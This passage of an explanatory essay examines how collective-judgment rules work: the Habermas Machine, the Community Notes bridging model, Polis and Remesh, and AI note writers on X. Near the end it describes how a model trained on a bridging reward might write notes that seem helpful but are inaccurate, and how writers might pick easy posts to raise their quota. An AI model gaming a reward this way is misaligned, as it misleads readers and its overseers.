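The Habermas Machine has been tested on groups of up to five. For 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues suggest splitting them into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then seeking agreement among clusters of tables. This could give a different result than considering everyone at once. Suppose nine people sit at three tables. The ideal points are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 at each of the first two tables, and everyone at the third is at 0.6. The tables' medians are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, so the median of the medians is 0.1, although five of the nine people are at 0.6. Random seating makes such cases less likely but doesn't rule them out.

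*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) applied related methods to a much harder dispute. Between April and July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders worked on joint statements, including demands to world leaders. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the final set. The participants were already committed to peace work, and without a comparison group the study can't isolate the effect of the rule used to rank the statements.

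Because reading and criticising drafts takes time, *Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Experiments without people may exaggerate how easily groups agree. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave language-model agents the initial answers of people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. In the two comparisons designed to be fairer, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, and the agents' agreement did not indicate whether the answer was right.

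## Community Notes: rewarding agreement across a divide

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), looks for agreement among more than a million raters using only their past ratings, whereas the Habermas Machine worked with groups of up to five people who first wrote down their opinions. Users write short notes that correct a post or add context to it, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Researchers call this kind of rule "bridging".

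### A rating in four parts

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, describe the algorithm. It codes a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating as

constant + rater term + note term + (rater's position × note's position)

The constant reflects how often raters in general choose "helpful", and the rater term reflects how lenient each rater is. The algorithm infers the positions, which lie on one line, from the ratings. Raters who judge the same notes alike end up close together. If a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their positions is positive and raises the predicted rating. The note term is what remains after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint, and it determines whether X shows the note.

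The 2022 version worked in five steps:

1. Drop notes with fewer than 5 ratings and raters with fewer than 10.
2. Find the values that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, which is 0.15 times the square of each term and 0.03 times the square of each position.
3. Label a note helpful if its note term is at least 0.40 and not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower. All other notes need more ratings.
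4. Drop raters whose early ratings matched these labels less than 66% of the time, along with authors of poorly rated notes. This removed about half of the raters.
5. Fit the model again and apply the same thresholds.

X has since added more models and conditions. According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), one condition is that a note's position must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

### Two notes with the same average

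Suppose raters form two equal camps at −0.7 and 0.7, and the constant and the average rater term add up to 0.15. Everyone in the camp at 0.7 rates note A helpful, but only 20% of the other camp do. In each camp, 60% of raters rate note B helpful. The table shows the values that fit these ratings if the raters' positions stay fixed.

| Note and raters | Rated helpful | Note term | Note position |
|---|---|---|---|
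| A, equal numbers from both camps | 60% | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| B, equal numbers from both camps | 60% | 0.45 | 0 |
| A, 80 of 100 ratings from the friendly camp | 84% | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| A, friendly camp only | 100% | 0.25 at most | 0.86 at most |

The two notes tie on the note term, but A fails the later condition on position and B passes it. Even this difference depends on how far apart the camps are. If they were at −1 and 1, A's position would be 0.40 and both notes would pass.

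The note term matters more when one camp supplies most of the ratings. In the third row, 84% of the ratings are helpful, exactly the share Birdwatch's earlier supermajority rule required. That rule would have shown A and rejected B. The new model attributes A's extra support to viewpoint and leaves its note term at 0.45.

When only the friendly camp rates note A, the data can't show whether the note is helpful or merely partisan. The model penalizes note terms five times as heavily as positions, so it attributes most of the praise to position. The note term then stays below the 0.40 threshold, however many ratings that camp adds.

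Other bridging rules rank B above A directly. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of two online deliberation platforms. Polis sorts users into groups by opinion and multiplies the groups' approval rates, which gives 0.20 for A and 0.36 for B. Remesh usually starts from known groups, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and applies a maximin rule to them. It takes the lowest approval rate among the groups, which gives 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B.

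Polis's rule can favour uneven support when groups differ in size. Suppose 70% of users are in one group and 30% in the other. If 60% of each group approve of a statement, it scores 0.36. If 43% of the larger group and everyone in the smaller one approve of it, total support is the same but the score is 0.43. Blair and colleagues mainly criticise both platforms for relying on a single division into groups. They propose averaging over many divisions, each separating the people who approve of one of the other statements from those who disapprove of it.

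### Where the line has its zero

Multiplying two positions may not look like the spatial model. But if a rater at t likes a note at x less as the squared distance between them grows, then

−(x − t)² = −t² − x² + 2tx

The first part depends only on the rater, the second only on the note, and the third is a product of their positions. Community Notes can therefore represent the spatial model exactly. The note term then includes −x², so it favours notes near zero, as well as notes that everyone finds clear and well sourced.

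The ratings don't determine where zero is on the scale of raters' positions. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting any number γ from every rater's position and adding γ times each note's position to its note term leaves every predicted rating unchanged. However, this shift can change the ranking of the notes.

In their example, three raters are at −0.5, 0 and 2. A left-leaning note at −1 has a quality of 0.8, and a right-leaning note at 1 has a quality of 0.6. The left-leaning note ranks first with zero in its original place, but the right-leaning note overtakes it if zero moves more than 0.1 to the right.

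In practice, the penalties determine where zero goes. Gamba and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, zero falls part of the way from the neutral viewpoint to the mean rater. In their simulations with equal penalties, it was about halfway when the mean was close to neutral. In the example, halfway is 0.25, which gives the right-leaning note a note term of 0.85 and the left-leaning one 0.55. The right-leaning note wins because the rater at 2 pulls the mean far enough to change the result, even though two of the three raters, including the median rater at 0, prefer the left-leaning note.

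X uses a stronger penalty on note terms, which should keep zero closer to the neutral viewpoint. If zero reached the mean rater, notes would rank by their average rating across all raters. Gamba and colleagues prove that no method can find the neutral viewpoint from ratings alone, so developers would need outside information, such as notes that experts have graded.

### One axis or two?

Black's theorem about the median rater requires all raters' positions to lie on one line. Community Notes offers an unusually large test of whether real disagreement fits on one line. In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second axis reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073, so they kept one. They had about 124,000 usable ratings and expected to add axes as the data grew.

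Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to X's public data in 2026, using up to 212.9 million ratings. To compare versions with different numbers of axes, they hid 2% of a more recent set of 55.7 million ratings and had each version predict the hidden ones. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how much each axis contributed to the total reduction in squared error.

| Number of axes | Prediction error | Contribution of the last axis added |
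|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | – |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 1% |

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. An earlier study they cite, covering 13 countries, likewise found that X's own axis matches independent measures of left and right. Raters with at least 50 ratings form two camps on the first axis but are spread continuously along the second, where notes about COVID and Ukraine are the farthest out.

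To check whether the second axis just reflects the topics of the notes, Andreou and Sirivianos learned raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of notes about COVID and Ukraine. For both topics, the second axis improved the predictions more than the first did. This is strong evidence of a second lasting difference in raters' viewpoints, although the researchers caution that it may not be the same as the trust axis in their main results.

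Median results can therefore describe these ratings only approximately. Most of the predictable disagreement lies along one line, but a second independent axis is enough to remove the guarantee that some position beats all others. Position also leaves 59% of the original squared error unexplained, even with three axes.

Studies of votes in legislatures also usually find one dominant axis, plus a second in some places and periods. But Andreou and Sirivianos cite work showing that strong party divisions can make votes look one-dimensional even when legislators disagree on several separate issues. Ratings of political fact-checks could look one-dimensional for the same reason. Raters of chatbot answers also judge length, tone and warnings, so there is even less reason to expect their ratings to fall along a single axis.

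### Bridging compared with a supermajority

Wojcik and colleagues compared their bridging algorithm with the old supermajority rule, in one of the few direct tests of two aggregation rules on the same kind of ratings. In a December 2021 survey of 7,387 Twitter users, people who saw a note chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by supermajority. The bridging notes also seemed more helpful than the baseline notes, by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats.

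The survey covered only 38 notes, and the researchers used it to choose among several algorithms, so luck may have inflated the winner's result. In a new survey in April 2022, the chosen algorithm's notes reduced agreement by 26%.

### Notes that never appear

In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published only 10.85% of notes overall. The rate was 27.2% for notes about scams, 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. Wojcik and colleagues deliberately accepted a low publication rate because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

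Many notes fail because too few people rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than 10 ratings, the minimum a note needs in practice. Only 7.76% of Greek notes are published, but Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that 11.68% would be if they received as many ratings as notes elsewhere.

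More ratings won't get a true note shown if one camp rejects it. In the two-camp illustration, a note with unanimous support from one camp and none from the other has a note term of 0.35, just below the threshold. Either camp can therefore block a note, accurate or not. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID and vaccines were entirely accurate, but that figure doesn't measure how many accurate notes stay hidden.

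Disagreement along the second axis may also keep notes from being published. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X published 71.5% of those nearest zero on the second axis and 11.7% of those farthest from it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. Fitting two axes wouldn't get them published under the current rule, because their note terms are low with one axis or two. X would have to decide whether to require agreement across both divides, which is stricter than the current rule, or across either one, which is more permissive.

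Decisions are also slow. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), human notes that earned a helpful label took a median of 5.9 hours to get it. The delay matters because a note can't affect people who have already shared the post. X tested a new way of combining scores in November 2025 in response to criticism of the delays, according to a submission to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions.

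Organized groups can also exploit the veto. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its claims as unhelpful. The note had earned a helpful label within about three hours, but lost it about a day after the appeal. The timing suggests the appeal worked, though the note might have lost its label anyway. Researchers found at least twenty other appeals by this channel and another.

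X's main defence in the 2022 algorithm was to exclude raters whose judgments often differed from the provisional labels. This removes careless raters but can also remove people who are right when most others are wrong. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the standard model gives all remaining raters equal influence after adjusting for viewpoint. It proposes estimating the quality of each rater's judgments and giving better raters more weight.

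### Language models that write notes

The same rule can also be used to train a language model. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would judge a draft note, and the system would calculate the note term from those predictions. Training would then make the language model more likely to write notes with high predicted note terms. As in DeepMind's consensus experiments, the reward model predicts people's judgments separately, and an explicit rule then combines them.

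The proposal includes no training results. Li and colleagues warn that the model might settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, or learn to write notes that seem helpful but aren't accurate. They suggest also rewarding unusual styles and approaches. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, which trains on citations and doesn't require agreement between groups.

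*Supernotes* (2024) tested using a language model to combine several proposed notes on a post into one. Participants found the combined notes more helpful than the best existing ones, and rated them higher for sources, clarity, coverage, context and lack of argumentative language. The Community Notes algorithm also gave them higher scores. The combined notes may have won agreement partly by including more information, so the result doesn't support the fear that notes must be bland to appeal broadly. But the participants were recruited for a study and judged the notes outside the platform.

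X began accepting notes from AI writers in September 2025, while leaving the ratings to people. A writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

(helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes counted

The calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Among human-written notes with enough ratings, 10.4% end up rated helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, and the difference gives a hit rate of only 1.4%.

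According to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. By June 2026, a single system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X showed to the public. Its developers, Miller and colleagues, work at SpaceXAI, the company that runs X. DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) also reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes.

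The Community Writer applies community judgments at several stages:

1. A model trained on past results picks posts that are likely to receive a helpful note.
2. Two language models research the post and write up to three drafts each. One is Grok 4.20 and the other is CN Grok, a version with extra training based on Community Notes data.
3. A smaller model, trained on raters' tags and note outcomes, picks the best draft from each.
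4. Further models reject drafts that are unlikely to succeed.
5. After submission, another model watches the ratings and deletes notes that are doing badly.

The system's notes received 22% of all ratings but made up more than half of the notes shown. The number of notes earning a helpful label each day rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, though AI writers may not account for the whole increase. Of the posts with a helpful note in June 2026, 42% had notes proposed only by AI writers, and 30% had notes proposed only by people.

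X also launched Collaborative Notes in February 2026. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reports that Grok writes a draft and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions.

### What the reward favours

If the reward is the note term and raters follow the spatial model, training should move a language model toward the line's zero. Gamba and colleagues also tested raters whose utility falls with squared distance, and the zero still moved with the mean rater. For the five raters who disagree about warnings, training would move the model to 0.3 if the zero were at their mean. If the model were limited to the three available responses, it would converge on the one at 0.5, as it would under average utility.

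A model can also earn a higher note term without changing its position, by adding good sources or writing more clearly. An empty, inoffensive note might do badly because both camps would find it useless. But any trick that makes a note seem reliable to both camps would earn the same reward as accuracy.

A writer can also improve its publication rate by choosing easier subjects, since X publishes notes on scams about four times as often as notes on immigration. The quota rewards selecting posts for their chance of success, as the Community Writer does in its first stage. Its large share of published notes could therefore come partly from the posts it picks rather than from better writing on divisive questions.

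*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* compared an AI writer's notes with human ones on X. Based on raters' judgments, 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human notes were labeled helpful, while 1.12% of the AI notes and 4.13% of the human notes were labeled unhelpful. Average note scores were similar. The AI notes may have received fewer labels of both kinds because they were cautious and few people loved or hated them. But the AI writer also submitted its notes later and received fewer ratings, which would leave more notes undecided too.

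The Community Writer's results are no easier to interpret, because they reflect the combined effects of post selection, drafting, filtering and deletion. Researchers could isolate the effect of a bridging reward by training two copies of a model on the same posts and ratings, one to raise average ratings and the other to raise note terms. They could then compare where the two models' notes fall on both axes, and have fact-checkers judge each note's accuracy without knowing which model wrote it.
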